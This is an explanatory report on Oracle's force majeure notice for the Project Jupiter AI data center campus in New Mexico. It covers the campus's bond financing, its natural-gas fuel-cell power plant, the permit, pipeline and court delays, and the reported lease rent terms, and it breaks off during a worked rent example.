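# Oracle's force majeure notice on the Project Jupiter AI data center

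## The September 2026 notice and the parties to it

On September 24, 2026, Bloomberg News reported that Oracle, the American software and cloud-computing company, had sent a force majeure notice to the developer of Project Jupiter, an AI data center campus under construction in southern New Mexico. Oracle cited a possible delay in securing electricity for the site. A force majeure clause excuses or postpones a party's duties under a contract when a listed event beyond its control prevents it from performing them. The developer is a unit of Blue Owl, an investment firm. Oracle has agreed to lease the campus and run it for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

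Reuters, summarizing Bloomberg's account that morning in KSL's *Oracle cites 'force majeure' to shield itself on data center*, reported that Oracle is trying to delay payments in case the campus fails to open in 2028 as planned, but would stay on as the main tenant. That reported aim is narrower than getting out of a contract, which companies often use force majeure clauses to do. The reports concern only Oracle's notice on Project Jupiter.

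### What the reports rest on

Bloomberg attributed its story to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify it at first, but by the afternoon had its own unnamed source. Its later story, carried by BNN Bloomberg as *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026), says this person confirmed the notice and the reason for it and described several terms that neither company has published. The person said that Oracle is responsible under the contract for securing power and cannot terminate the lease under any circumstances. The person also said that Blue Owl has about $3 billion of its own money in the project, that Oracle must cover the cost of the debt, and that the notice would lengthen the period in which Oracle pays a lower, development-stage rent. Most of these claims would reassure Blue Owl's investors, so they call for some caution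 until someone can check them against the lease.

Oracle has neither confirmed nor denied the notice publicly. The company told Reuters that "Project Jupiter remains on our planned schedule" and that it was "reimagining" the power plan. It also told CNBC that it was fully committed to New Mexico, according to *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026). Blue Owl came closer to confirming the notice, taking its existence for granted when it told Bloomberg that "this notice does not change the financial commitments to this multi-year ..."

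There is fairly good evidence that the notice exists, but much less for its contents. Neither the notice nor the lease is public, and neither is the date Oracle sent the notice. September 24 is the date of the news. Oracle's running list of campus announcements, *AI Data Centers*, has dozens of entries on Project Jupiter up to October 23, 2026, but none is about the notice, including the September 24 entry, which is about crop research.

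Oracle's claim to be on schedule does not contradict the reports, because a tenant can give notice of a possible delay while still planning to finish on time.

### The campus

Project Jupiter is in Santa Teresa, an unincorporated part of Doña Ana County near the Mexican border. In a September 2025 fact sheet, Oracle (2025) described four buildings on 1,400 acres, and Reuters gave the same acreage a year later. But on a press tour in October 2026, Mahesh Thiagarajan, the head of Oracle's cloud division, put the whole campus at "about 700 acres" (Casillas, 2026, *ABC-7 gets behind-the-scenes look at Project Jupiter data center construction site*). Oracle merged two planned power sites into one in spring 2026, which may explain part of the gap, but this is a guess.

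The campus is also commonly measured by its power plant's full output, 2.45 gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, and it measures how much electricity a plant can deliver, or a user can draw, at one moment. *OpenAI Stargate*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI infrastructure, cites a forecast of about 11 gigawatts for New York City's peak summer demand. Project Jupiter's plant at full output could cover more than a fifth of that.

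Oracle (2026) said in April that the fuel cells supplying the site will have a maximum capacity of 2.45 gigawatts. Some press accounts treat this figure as computing power, but the computers will draw less because cooling uses some of the power and a plant of this kind needs some reserve. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 1.75 gigawatts for computing equipment by the end of 2028, enough to run the equivalent of about 5.1 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit of comparison.

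The fuel cells will form a microgrid, a power system that serves one site. They make electricity from natural gas by chemical reaction instead of burning it in turbines. *Stargate Project Jupiter*, a profile by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, found no public plan to connect the campus to the regional grid. If the microgrid is late, the buildings have no obvious second source of electricity.

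Construction of the buildings is well ahead of the power plant's. Epoch AI's satellite monitoring showed land clearing in October 2025, foundations for two of the main buildings by February 2026, and structural work on the main buildings by late June, when no building was operating or had a finished roof. Epoch AI estimates a completion date of December 31, 2028. It added a year to the end-of-2027 date in a stormwater permit because of the state of the site.

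Project officials said about 4,400 construction workers were employed at the site by the October tour. Casillas saw a cooling center going up and walked through an unfinished building. Oracle also showed reporters where it expects to install 7,000 fuel cells. *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (Gentin, 2026) reports that work on the microgrid had not begun because the developers were waiting for the state's decision on an air permit. By September 30, Oracle had awarded more than $994 million in contracts to 30 New Mexico firms and had paid over $160 million of that amount, according to company figures in *Oracle awards nearly $1 billion in contracts to New Mexico businesses* (Lopez, 2026).

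### What the $165 billion figure measures

News stories often describe Project Jupiter as a $165 billion data center. The number comes from a tax arrangement. In a resolution of August 26, 2025, Doña Ana County (2025) capped the industrial revenue bonds it would issue for the project at $165 billion and divided that sum as follows.

| Bond series | What it covers | Company | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
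| 2025A | Power plant, batteries and microgrid | Yucca Growth Infrastructure | $15 billion |
| 2025B | Four data center buildings | Red Chiles A, B, C and D | $25 billion |
| 2025C | The tenant's equipment inside the buildings | Green Chile Ventures | $125 billion |

Under the resolution, only a parent or affiliate of the companies may buy the bonds, so unlike ordinary bonds, they raise no money from outside investors. The county takes ownership of the property on paper and leases it back to the companies for up to 30 years. The companies pay the county enough rent to cover what it owes on the bonds, and that money returns to their own corporate groups.

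The companies do save on taxes, though. County-owned property is exempt from property tax, and the companies can buy equipment without paying state sales taxes, according to the Bloomberg News article *AI data centers near tax break with $165B of phantom debt* in Accounting Today. In exchange, they promised to pay the county $300 million over time, and the county takes on no debt.

Christopher Muirhead, the county's bond attorney, told Bloomberg that the company had calculated the $165 billion in its application as the total investment in the project. Salas (2025) reports in *BOCC approve inducement for $165 billion for AI data center* that he said at the August meeting that the number "ties to what the company anticipates." A leaflet from the developers, Project Jupiter (2025), describes it as private investment over the life of the project. The figure is therefore a ceiling based on the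 developers' own long-range forecast, and it is a poor measure of how much anyone has spent or borrowed so far.

About three quarters of the total is for equipment. AI chips age quickly, so a forecast for the life of the project may well include replacements, although the bond papers don't list them separately. Epoch AI estimates that the capital cost at completion in late 2028 will be $66.3 billion, or two fifths of the headline figure.

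The bond papers also help separate Oracle's share from the landlord's. In Doña Ana County's *Bond Purchase Agreement* (2025), dated November 12, Oracle America agreed to buy $124,999,925,000 of the equipment bonds issued for Green Chile Ventures. Only a parent or affiliate may buy the bonds, so Green Chile Ventures is presumably an Oracle company and the equipment is Oracle's responsibility. The disputed rent is for the buildings, so $165 billion is the wrong figure to compare with the notice. Reuters, citing media reports, put the bank loans at $18 billion. Blue Owl's $3 billion brings the total to $21 billion, close to the $25 billion listed for buildings in the county's table.

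### Who has a contract with whom

OpenAI is the final customer. It buys computing from Oracle, which will own the chips, and does not rent the buildings itself. Project Jupiter is part of Stargate, the $500 billion AI infrastructure plan led by OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and Oracle. OpenAI announced Doña Ana County as one of five new Stargate sites on September 23, 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025). Three days later, Stack Infrastructure (2025), which is constructing the buildings, described the campus as part of Oracle's commitment to deliver up to 4.5 gigawatts of additional Stargate capacity.

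Oracle is the tenant, as it publicly confirmed in January 2026 in *Oracle Advances American AI Innovation and Local Economic Prosperity in New Mexico* (Pitcock, 2026). Cleanview reports that the lease runs for 18 years. Oracle owes computing to OpenAI and rent to its landlord.

The landlord is a project company, a separate legal entity that owns one project, borrows against it and leases it to a tenant. Blue Owl supplied the equity and a group of banks supplied the loans. Sources disagree about which firm is behind the lease. Cleanview names BorderPlex Digital Assets, a developer based in Austin, as Oracle's lessor. Reuters reports that Oracle pays rent to Blue Owl and sent the notice to a Blue Owl unit. The Reuters version is more likely to be right because it is later, it traces the rent to the party with money at stake, and it fits the county's papers, which place the buildings in companies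 separate from the power plant. The press accounts do not give the legal name of the entity that received the notice.

Oracle's notice concerns the commercial lease. The county's lease is a separate agreement between the county and the companies, and it exists for the tax savings.

Four other firms build or supply the campus:

- Stack Infrastructure, which Blue Owl owns, is constructing the data center buildings. It normally leases finished capacity to technology companies.
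- BorderPlex Digital Assets brought the project to the county together with Stack. When Oracle changed the power plan in April 2026, its announcement gave BorderPlex a looser role, "supporting Project Jupiter's success" while pursuing other energy projects in the state.
- Yucca Growth Infrastructure is the company that the county's resolution assigns to develop and operate the power plant.
- Bloom Energy, a California manufacturer, will supply the fuel cells. They replace the gas turbines and diesel generators of the original design.

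Oracle and Bloom have a financial tie beyond this sale. In October 2025 Bloom agreed to give Oracle a warrant, a right to buy up to 3,531,073 Bloom shares at a fixed price of $113.28 each. Willis's *Oracle got Bloom warrant valued at $251.6 million* found that neither company had explained how much Project Jupiter had to do with the warrant.

Oracle also promised, in a 2026 press release, to pay for its own electricity and to fund the project's energy infrastructure in full, so that local rates would not rise. Together with the Reuters source's account of the contract, this means Oracle is citing trouble with a power supply that it has to secure and pay for itself, which makes the notice seem less simple than a tenant's complaint about a late landlord.

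### Timeline

- **August 15, 2025:** Three unnamed companies apply to Doña Ana County for the bonds, as opponents of the project later set out in a court filing, *Motion for Stay* (2025).
- **August 26, 2025:** County commissioners vote 4–1 for the resolution with the $165 billion ceiling.
- **September 19, 2025:** Commissioners approve the bond ordinance, again by 4–1, according to the Albuquerque Journal.
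- **September 23, 2025:** OpenAI names the county as a Stargate site.
- **September–October 2025:** Construction begins.
- **November 12, 2025:** Date of Oracle's agreement to buy the equipment bonds.
- **January 23, 2026:** Oracle confirms that it is the tenant.
- **March 2026:** The New Mexico State Land Office denies permits for a gas pipeline to the site.
- **April 27, 2026:** Oracle and BorderPlex replace the planned turbines with Bloom fuel cells, and the air permit process starts again.
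- **August 2026:** The pipeline's date slips from August 15, 2026 to February 1, 2027, according to The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026).
- **September 24, 2026:** Bloomberg reports the force majeure notice.
- **October 13, 2026:** Oracle takes reporters around the site, where work on the microgrid has yet to start.

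## Why the campus had no assured power supply

Oracle plans to run Project Jupiter on electricity from a private power plant next to the data center. The plant first needs an air permit from the New Mexico Environment Department, the state's pollution regulator. It then has to be built and supplied with natural gas, by pipeline or some other means. When the force majeure notice became public, the state had not issued the permit, work on the plant had not begun, and a state official had twice refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land.

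### Power from the site instead of the grid

*We've Overhauled Project Jupiter's Power Plan* (Robin, 2026), written on Oracle's behalf, explains that the plant will operate "behind the meter", sending electricity straight to the data center rather than through the public grid. The campus's only link to the grid will be a small substation, similar in scale to one for a residential area. It will supply the office building, help start up and test equipment, and provide limited power in an emergency. It is far too small to run the computers if the plant is late.

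Oracle's main public reason for this design, given in March in its *Building a Sustainable Future in New Mexico* (2026), is to keep the campus from affecting residents' electricity bills. The size of the campus is probably another reason. Its plant would have a capacity of 2,462 megawatts, while the entire system of El Paso Electric, the local utility, has about 2,900. The utility could not quickly take on a customer that large.

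A data center that buys from a utility has to wait for the utility to find capacity and build lines. Oracle, whose lease reportedly requires it to secure the power, avoided that wait, but the project has to do a power company's work, including getting permits and fuel.

Robin also wrote that the plant will have more capacity than the data center needs, because its designers allowed for worst-case failures, and that Oracle would like to sell the surplus to the region. Selling it would require a much larger grid connection. So far, Oracle has only said that it wants one.

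### The change from turbines to fuel cells

The original turbine design had two plants, the East and West Microgrids. Acoma LLC submitted the air permit paperwork in November 2025, according to News From The States, which carries articles from state newsrooms. The paperwork allowed for as much greenhouse gas as New Mexico's two largest cities emit together. State lawmakers, including Representative Angelica Rubio of Las Cruces, asked for a public hearing.

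Oracle was still urging the state to approve the gas-fired plants in early March 2026. Oracle America withdrew an air permit application on March 19, according to state records. On April 27, Yucca Growth Infrastructure, the power plant's developer, applied for a permit for a single plant of Bloom fuel cells. The department declared this application complete on May 27, according to its list of permit documents, and the public comment period opened in early June.

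The new design restarted the permit process about five months after the first filings. Oracle presents the change as a response to the community. Robin acknowledged that residents were asking how they could believe a company whose story had changed, and answered that fuel cells were better for local air and water. Fuel cells do greatly reduce most local pollutants. But some of the delay in 2026 came from the decision by Oracle and its partners to change the design.

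### How the fuel cells work

The New Mexico Environment Department's *Statement of Basis* (2026), a draft technical review dated July 29, describes how the fuel cells work. Each cell has a solid ceramic sheet between two coatings, the anode and the cathode. Natural gas enters on the anode side and mixes with steam, which breaks the gas down into a hydrogen-rich fuel at 700 to 900 degrees Celsius. Air flows past the cathode, and oxygen from the air passes through the ceramic as charged particles and combines with the fuel.

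This reaction produces an electric current, along with water, heat and carbon dioxide. The cell reuses the water and heat to make more steam, so it needs little water after the first fill. It has no flame, so it produces very little nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that forms when burning fuel heats the air. But the exhaust, once dried, is about 95 percent carbon dioxide, and the plant will release it into the air. Robin argued that the design makes it easier to add carbon capture later, or to switch to hydrogen or biogas if those fuels become commercially viable.

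Bloom packs hundreds of cells into a module and several modules into a cabinet called an Energy Server, which produces 325 kilowatts, though some smaller ones produce 260. The plant would need at least about 7,600 cabinets to reach 2,462 megawatts, so the 7,000 fuel cells Oracle described to reporters in October are presumably a rounded count of cabinets. The cabinets would share 2,275 exhaust stacks. About 95 separate units would remove sulfur from the gas before it reached the cells.

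Nobody has run a Bloom plant of anything like this size. The state's reviewers compared it with other projects:

| Bloom project | Capacity (megawatts) | Status in the July 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 2,462 | Application under review |
| Yellow BOX Partners, Texas | 560 | Approved, not built |
| Red Lion, Delaware | 24.9 | Operating |
| Intel, Santa Clara, California | About 20 | Operating |
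| AEP Ohio | 7 | Construction started in 2026 |

Project Jupiter's plant would be about 100 times as large as the largest operating plant on the list. The reviewers called the technology proven and commercially operational, but they reserved the right to reexamine whether it could do what the application promised. Since the plant consists of thousands of identical cabinets, a failure in one shouldn't matter much. Delivering, connecting and controlling so many at once is probably the harder problem.

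### What the plant would emit

*Project Jupiter air quality permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D'Ammassa, 2026) reported in July that the plant would emit 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. That figure matches the 10,144,115 tons in Yucca's calculations, which included a 15 percent safety margin. The department rejected the margin, and its draft permit now gives 8,820,970 tons. These are short tons, so the permit's figure is about 8 million metric tons.

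Both numbers assume that every fuel cell runs at full power all year. Real emissions should be lower, since Oracle expects to have spare capacity. The New Mexico Environment Department's draft *New Source Review Permit* (2026) would cap the plant's gas use at 136,782 million cubic feet a year. By the standard federal conversion factor, that much gas contains enough carbon to make roughly 8.2 million tons of carbon dioxide, so the state's figure looks about right for a plant running at full power.

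The draft permit includes the greenhouse gas total for reporting purposes only, so the state would limit these emissions indirectly, through the caps on gas and electricity. It would set direct limits on local pollutants. Oracle's *New Mexico Environment Department Letter* (2026), sent in support of the permit, compares the new plan with the January application.

| Pollutant | Draft permit (tons a year) | Cut from the January plan, according to Oracle |
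|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 37.2 | 92% |
| Particulate matter | 75.4 | 83% |
| Carbon monoxide | 161.2 | 67% |
| Volatile organic compounds | 124.0 | 38% |
| Greenhouse gases | 8,820,970 (not a limit) | 21% (carbon dioxide only) |

Fuel cells avoid most of the pollution that comes from burning gas, but they still use gas, so carbon dioxide falls by only about a fifth. Supporters and opponents can therefore both cite accurate numbers, one side on local air and the other on the climate.

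Low emissions of local pollutants would also spare Yucca's plant a stricter federal review, called Prevention of Significant Deterioration. A new plant of this type faces that review if it emits 250 tons or more a year of a regulated pollutant, though greenhouse gases alone do not trigger it. Yucca's plant would stay below the threshold for every pollutant that can. But under a condition set by the state, the plant could face the review as though construction had never started if the company later added turbines or engines.

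The draft permit also bans temporary generators and allows only the fuel cells to provide power, including backup power. Rented turbines or diesel generators are an obvious stopgap when a developer's main supply is late, but at Project Jupiter they would need a new permit and might put the existing one at risk.

### The public comments

By July 6, the department had received about 22,500 comments on the fuel-cell application, along with reports that some used the names of people who had not known about them or had not agreed to them. *New Mexico Environment Department to hold hearing for Project Jupiter data center* (Bowling, 2026) reported on July 8 that the state had decided to hold a public hearing after high public interest and complaints about the use of residents' names.

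Some of the comments had come through Oracle's campaign, which sent outreach teams into the community and ran a website, ProjectJupiterTogether.com, with a form that passed comments to the state. In Oracle's *Project Jupiter Statement* (2026), company vice president Michael Egbert said the site had forwarded every comment it received, including hundreds against the project. Egbert described the disputed submissions as a small number and said that the ones the company had finished checking were genuine comments from people who shared a name with someone else, but that others needed more investigation.

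The department put the complaints into the official case record. Oracle was investigating a system that its own side had set up, so its account is not independent. Even if every comment were genuine, 22,500 submissions gathered partly by paid campaigns and advocacy groups would be a poor guide to public opinion in Doña Ana County.

### The hearing and the court case

The state first scheduled the hearing for October 19 in Sunland Park, a town near the site, according to KANW's *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit* (2026). Max Shepherd, a lawyer, was the hearing officer. The hearing officer runs the proceeding, and the state's environment secretary decides the case.

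Yucca's lawyers objected that an October hearing would leave the department too little time to decide on the permit. Its deadline was November 23, 180 days after it declared the application complete. Shepherd replied that the case was highly technical and that extending the deadline would be better. But days later Shepherd granted the developer's request for an earlier hearing, News From The States reported, and set it for September 14.

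The developer's case for speed was partly financial. A lawyer for the developer said it would lose $325 million a month from November, according to KANW's *Hearing for Project Jupiter data center’s air quality permit application rescheduled* (2026). The exact figure deserves some caution because it comes from one side in a dispute over dates. But it shows that by the start of August, weeks before the notice became public, the developer was already estimating the cost of a late permit.

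The earlier date left opponents less time to prepare. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Amended Notice of Public Hearing* (2026), filed on August 12, required anyone who wanted to present technical evidence to submit their witnesses' complete testimony by August 24. People already following the case had known the new schedule since July 29, almost four weeks before the deadline, but anyone who learned of it from the notice had only 12 days.

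New Energy Economy, a clean energy organization in Santa Fe, asked Shepherd to dismiss or postpone the application, arguing that Yucca did not have the fuel supply it needed. In New Mexico Environment Department's *Order* (2026), Shepherd told the parties to respond quickly. Shepherd withdrew that instruction a few days later. New Mexico Environment Department's *Sua Sponte Order* (2026), which Shepherd issued without a request from either side, explains that the group had not established the facts on which its motion depended, so the motion was not ready for a decision.

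New Energy Economy then went to the New Mexico Supreme Court. It questioned whether a hearing was premature while the pipeline still lacked approvals, and it objected to how Shepherd had run the case. Searchlight New Mexico's *New Mexico Supreme Court pauses Project Jupiter permitting processes* reports that Shepherd had brought the hearing forward and refused requests for discovery, the process in which each side can demand information from the other. The group argued that together these decisions denied opponents a meaningful chance to be heard. An Oracle spokesperson answered that the state's process included a thorough technical review and many opportunities for public input.

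Other opponents had asked in August that Shepherd be disqualified. They argued that the department wanted to approve the project and that Shepherd had not given them a fair proceeding. Shepherd stepped aside that month.

On Sunday, August 23, the Supreme Court issued two unanimous orders. One paused the air permit hearing and the other temporarily stopped some of the water use for construction, according to KUNM's news roundup *FBI sets $25,000 minimum reward for dozens of unsolved Indian Country cases* (2026). Yucca asked the court to at least let the parties keep filing papers. It warned that a continued pause could make the November 23 deadline "impossible to meet", News From The States reported. The justices refused on September 1, again unanimously and without explanation, and September 14 passed with no hearing.

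The court unanimously lifted the pause on September 17 and denied the environmental group's challenge (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026) reports two failed challenges in all.

The court's halt lasted 25 days and ended a week before the news of Oracle's notice. Oracle may have sent the notice during the halt. But the delay continued after the court ruled in the project's favor, so the lawsuit explains only part of it.

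### From the ruling to December

The state could not hold the September hearing a few weeks late because Shepherd had left, the old filing deadlines had passed, and the technical evidence was still changing.

In July, the department concluded from computer modeling that the plant would not cause or contribute to a violation of any air quality standard. In October, reporters obtained staff emails about newer modeling. According to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026), staff noted that some estimates of pollutant concentrations had doubled.

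A concentration is the amount of a pollutant in the air at a given place. It can double in a model because of new assumptions about weather, stack positions or terrain, even if the plant emits no more than before. A doubling matters more if the first estimate was close to the limit. For ozone, the July review estimated an effect of 0.18 micrograms per cubic meter, and twice that would still be far below 1.96, the threshold for an effect large enough to matter. Other pollutants may have been closer to their limits. The emails are a good reason to examine the new modeling at a hearing, but they do not show that the plant would break the law.

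The modeling is more sensitive because the plant's coordinates put it about four miles west of the Sunland Park nonattainment area, where the air already fails the federal ozone standard. The state concluded in July that the plant would not significantly worsen ozone there.

By the end of October, the permit timetable was in dispute. *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (Searchlight New Mexico, 2026) called the schedule unrealistic, and neither the department nor a hearing officer was willing to make an official decision about it. On November 5, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026) reported that the state and the developers had jointly asked for a later hearing. The developers had spent the summer asking for a faster permit, and this was the first time they had said they wanted to slow it down. They may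 have decided that a rushed permit would be too easy to overturn, though this is a guess.

The November 23 deadline has passed. The department's list of permit documents, with entries up to October 27, includes no final permit. No published report up to early December shows that the state has held the hearing or made a decision.

### The Green Chile pipeline

A permit would let Yucca build the plant, but the fuel cells also need gas. Transwestern Pipeline Company, owned by Dallas-based Energy Transfer, has proposed supplying it through a new pipeline, the Green Chile Project. The pipeline would run about 17 miles from an existing El Paso Natural Gas line and cost about $60 million, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's $66.3 billion estimate for the campus.

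The pipeline would carry about 400 million cubic feet of gas a day. One day's flow would heat Española, a town of more than 10,000 people, for a winter, according to experts cited by KANW (2026). At full power, the plant would use about 375 million cubic feet a day, nearly all of the pipeline's capacity.

Most of the pipeline's route crosses federal land. The Interior Department used emergency procedures from 2025 to shorten the environmental review from the usual year to 14 days. The Bureau of Land Management then authorized the pipeline to cross 16 miles of public land, according to its *BLM issues rights-of-way for Green Chile Natural Gas Pipeline*.

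The obstacle was 0.63 miles of state trust land, which Energy Transfer applied on February 14 to lease for five years, according to The Durango Herald. New Mexico's State Land Office manages this land to earn money for schools and other public institutions. State Land Commissioner Stephanie Garcia Richard refused the application in March, as KANW's *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline* (2026) reported. Energy Transfer asked for reconsideration, and she refused again in July.

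Garcia Richard's reason, given in the July letter, was that the pipeline would "undoubtedly" benefit the project's investors, developers and tenants but did not appear to offer significant benefits for state lands, News From The States reported. Requiring such benefits is reasonable for an office whose job is to earn money from its land. A company might be able to meet that requirement with a better offer or avoid it with a different route. Garcia Richard's term ends on December 31, 2026, and a new commissioner could see the matter differently.

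The pipeline's target date has slipped by almost six months, to February 1, 2027. The company can meet that date only if it settles the route and gets its remaining approvals in time.

The permit and the pipeline have also been delaying each other. In its report on the earlier turbine plan, News From The States wrote that the pipeline could move forward only if the state approved the air permits. New Energy Economy argued in a petition, covered in *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request* (Bowling, 2026), that the state should not hold a hearing on the permit until the pipeline had approval. If both views had prevailed, neither project could have gone first. The Supreme Court's September ruling removed this obstacle to the permit by letting the state go ahead while the pipeline was still unsettled.

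Yucca's application documents, however, support part of the opponents' case. They show that the fuel cells rely on "a robust natural gas pipeline system", according to KSFR (2026). The project could therefore win its permit and still have no gas to run the plant.

### Gas by truck

Press reports describe trucked gas, which is already in use near Salt Lake City, as a fallback. It would cost about four times as much as pipeline gas. The usual method is to chill the gas into a liquid, drive it to the site in tankers, and warm it back into gas.

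The number of trucks depends on how much of the campus is running. A typical road tanker holds about 10,000 gallons of liquefied gas, which becomes a little over 800,000 cubic feet of gas when warmed. At full power, the plant would need about 450 loads a day, or one every three minutes. A first phase using a tenth of the plant would need about 45 loads a day, which is much more realistic.

Trucks could therefore cover a gap of some months while the first buildings start up, at a high price, but they are not a practical way to run the whole campus for years. They might also require further permission from the state, because its review does not authorize heaters that produce emissions. To avoid that, the project would have to warm the liquid gas without burning fuel. The fuel cells would still need the air permit, wherever their gas comes from.

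### Other objections and Oracle's replies

Opponents' broadest objection is to the plant's effect on the climate. Local news reports often note that it could emit more greenhouse gas each year than Albuquerque and Las Cruces combined. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Legal Notice and Preliminary Determination for an Air Quality Permit* gave the greenhouse gas emissions only as more than 75,000 tons a year, while the figure in the draft permit is almost 118 times that. The notice was accurate, but a resident who read only the notice could not have told how large the plant was.

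Oracle answers that the project needs a fuel available today at this scale, and that natural gas already supplies nearly 40 percent of the country's grid electricity. It also says the new design offers a clearer path to complying with the Energy Transition Act, New Mexico's clean electricity law. That path depends on cheap hydrogen, biogas or carbon capture, and Oracle has given no date for any of them. The draft permit allows only natural gas as fuel, so switching to another fuel would also need the state's approval.

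Water is the other main complaint in this desert county. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, alleged that the state engineer's office had broken state law by approving emergency drilling. That challenge led to the August order against some construction water use. Oracle's promises may well be sound, but they are mostly about water use after construction, so they don't address the complaint about water for construction. Oracle says the cooling system will recirculate liquid in sealed pipes, the fuel cells need no continuous supply, and water for both will come from a well that is unfit for drinking, under an existing owner's rights.

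Oracle has also made an economic case. In *Public Review Opens for Updated Project Jupiter Power Plan* (2026) and its July letter, it promised $360 million for schools, infrastructure and local services, $50 million for local water systems and $6.9 million for job training and other programs. It expects about 1,500 lasting jobs. These benefits matter to the county's politics, but the air permit depends on whether the plant meets pollution rules.

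### Which step controls the opening date

Work on the microgrid cannot start without the air permit, and the pipeline's progress may also depend on the permit. The buildings are well ahead of the power plant and are not causing the delay.

If the pipeline arrives in February 2027, it will be almost two years ahead of Epoch AI's estimated completion date of December 31, 2028. It could slip by another year and still be in time for much of the campus. The permit can slip less, because the longest job comes after it. If the state issued the permit on January 1, 2027, builders would have 24 months to install 2,462 megawatts. That is about 103 megawatts a month, or about four times the capacity of Red Lion, the largest operating plant in the state's comparison. If the permit came in July 2027, they would have to install about 137 megawatts a month.

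This is easier than it sounds, partly because Bloom makes its cabinets in factories and could stockpile them while it waits. The campus can also open in stages, since the first building needs only part of the plant. Oracle could therefore meet a 2028 opening date for some of the computers and miss it for others.

Other equipment also could not easily make up for a late permit. The grid connection is too small, the draft permit forbids temporary generators, and trucks can replace the pipeline but not the fuel cells. Oracle said in September that the project remained on schedule. That may have been true of the buildings, but the project had already missed the September hearing date that its developer had requested for the power plant.

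## How the lease payments work and what the notice changes

Oracle reportedly pays a lower rent during construction and a higher one once the operating term of the lease begins. With the notice, it wants to put off the increase if the power is late. The lease is private, so most of what is known about these payments comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters and Bloomberg.

### The reported terms

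Under the terms Reuters' source described in a story carried by BNN Bloomberg, Oracle bears most of the risk. It has to secure the power, cover the cost of the debt and stay in the lease whatever happens. It also pays Blue Owl a return on the roughly $3 billion of equity that Blue Owl has in the project. The return is 9 percent a year during development, and the source expected around 11 percent after completion.

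The source called the 11 percent a "levered yield", meaning the cash left for the owner each year after debt costs, divided by the money the owner put in. It differs from the total return on the investment. If Blue Owl collected 11 percent a year for 15 years and the buildings were then worthless, it would have earned 7 to 8 percent a year overall, because part of each payment would be repaying the original $3 billion. To earn more, Blue Owl needs the buildings to be worth something when the lease ends.

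The debt matters more to Blue Owl than the yield does, because Blue Owl's equity is only about a seventh of the $21 billion that it and the banks have committed. Even at 1.5 percent, interest on the $18 billion of loans would be $270 million a year, as much as Blue Owl's entire return during development. Under the reported terms, Oracle pays the interest. If the project company had to pay it out of Blue Owl's return, a delay could wipe out that return.

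Oracle may have had little choice about such terms. In an article about Oracle's planned data center in Michigan, Construction Owners quoted an unnamed person familiar with the financing who said Oracle was getting more onerous lease terms than Amazon or Microsoft. The person said landlords preferred tenants with more experience and less speculative plans. This is one person's view, and the article concerns another site, but their account is consistent with the New Mexico terms.

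### The two rent stages

Oracle pays the lower, development-stage rent until the operating term begins, and the full rent after that. According to Reuters' source, the notice would extend the development stage. Blue Owl would still receive the full rent for as long as originally planned, but those payments would start later.

Suppose, for illustration, that the full rent was due to start on July 1, 2028 and run for 15 years, to June 30, 2043. A six-month postponement would move the start to January 1, 2029 and the end to December 31, 2043. Oracle would have the campus for six months longer and would pay the lower development-stage rent from July through December 2028.

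The reports do not say exactly what starts the full rent. Presumably it can start while the campus is still without power, either on a fixed date or when Blue Owl finishes the buildings. That would make sense in a lease under which the landlord supplies the buildings and the tenant supplies the electricity. In many leases, the tenant starts paying when the landlord hands over a finished building. If Project Jupiter's lease worked only that way, and a building without power did not count as finished, Oracle would have little need for a notice because a delay in power would also delay the rent.

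TechRadar quoted a quarterly filing in which Oracle listed $248 billion of lease commitments as of November 30, 2025, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity. Oracle generally expected these leases to begin by its fiscal 2028, which ends in May 2028, and to run for 15 to 19 years. Project Jupiter's lease is probably among them, though this is unconfirmed. If it is, it could begin about seven months before December 31, 2028, when Epoch AI estimates the campus will be complete. Oracle might then owe full rent on a partly running campus, even if construction went roughly as Epoch AI expects.

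The notice has probably not changed any payment yet. Oracle would be paying the development-stage rent in late 2026 with or without the notice, and if the campus opens on time, Oracle will have no postponement to claim.

### Six months or three years

Bloomberg's sources described a postponement much longer than six months, which is a convenient example partly because the gas pipeline has already been delayed by almost that long. Oracle could delay rent by three years once payments are due if both sides agree that a force majeure event linked to the power commitments has occurred, according to *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*, a summary of the Bloomberg story in the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal. Oracle would still cover other interim costs and owe the full lease term later.

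This account agrees with Reuters' that Oracle would eventually owe rent for the whole term, but the two may differ on what Oracle pays in the meantime. Reuters' source said Oracle would keep paying the development-stage rent. A "delay on rent" could mean the same thing, if the interim costs include that rent, or it could mean that Oracle would pay the debt costs and nothing to Blue Owl. The Reuters version is more specific and probably more accurate, but the difference is worth hundreds of millions of dollars over three years.

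Three years may also be a maximum. If so, a six-month delay would not give Oracle the full three years, and it is unclear from the summary how the lease determines the amount of time Oracle gets. The state's schedule for the air permit was still in dispute at the end of October, Searchlight New Mexico reported, so neither side could have known how much time Oracle would need.

### A worked example

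The example below covers only Blue Owl's return on its equity. The real rent schedule is not public, so the figures use an assumed duration and discount rate to illustrate how the reported terms would work.

The yearly amounts are simple:

- Development-stage return: 9% × $3 billion = $270 million a year.
- Full return: 11% × $3 billion = $330 million a year.
- Difference: $60 million a year, or $5 million a month.

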